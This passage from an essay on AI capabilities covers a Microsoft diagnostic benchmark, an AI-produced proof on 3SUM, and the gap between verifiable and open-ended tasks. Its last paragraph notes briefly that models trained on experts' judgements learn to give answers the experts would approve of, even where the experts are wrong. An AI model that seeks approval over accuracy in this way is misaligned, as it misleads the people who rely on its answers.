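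Real patients are harder to question than simulated ones, and a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a better outcome. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish how patients would fare. Microsoft has arranged a study of the system at a Boston hospital.

### Proofs and other answers that can be checked

In mathematics, AI systems have produced results that no expert had, which none of the prediction tests can show. One is the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture. Another, from October 2026, is especially relevant because it contradicted what the literature had led people to expect. It concerns the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed that the time needed must grow essentially with the square of the list's length, and they built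 many other results on that assumption. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted it by lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

A vote among everyone who had written about 3SUM would have supported the assumption. The model therefore did something that pooling opinions cannot do, which counts against the argument that language models can only repeat a field's consensus. The result is weaker evidence for scaling, because much of it may come from discarding failed proofs and training on successful ones, both of which require a reliable way to check answers.

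That condition is central to *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), in which Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be verified and its performance on open-ended ones. The proofs are the clearest example of verifiable tasks. Forecasts and diagnoses fall somewhere between the two, because the answer eventually becomes known but may take months, and luck affects whether a sound forecast turns out right.

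Tools are already good at checking whether quotations are accurate and cited papers exist. But much of a literature review depends on judgements that no program can verify, such as how much weight to give a flawed trial, and specialists may disagree about these for years. Developers can train models on experts' judgements, but the models then learn to give answers the experts would approve of, even where the experts are wrong. Wen and colleagues' approach is a partial alternative because it rewards a model for correctly predicting the results of later experiments. It would work best in fields that run many quick experiments, and least well where a single trial takes a decade.
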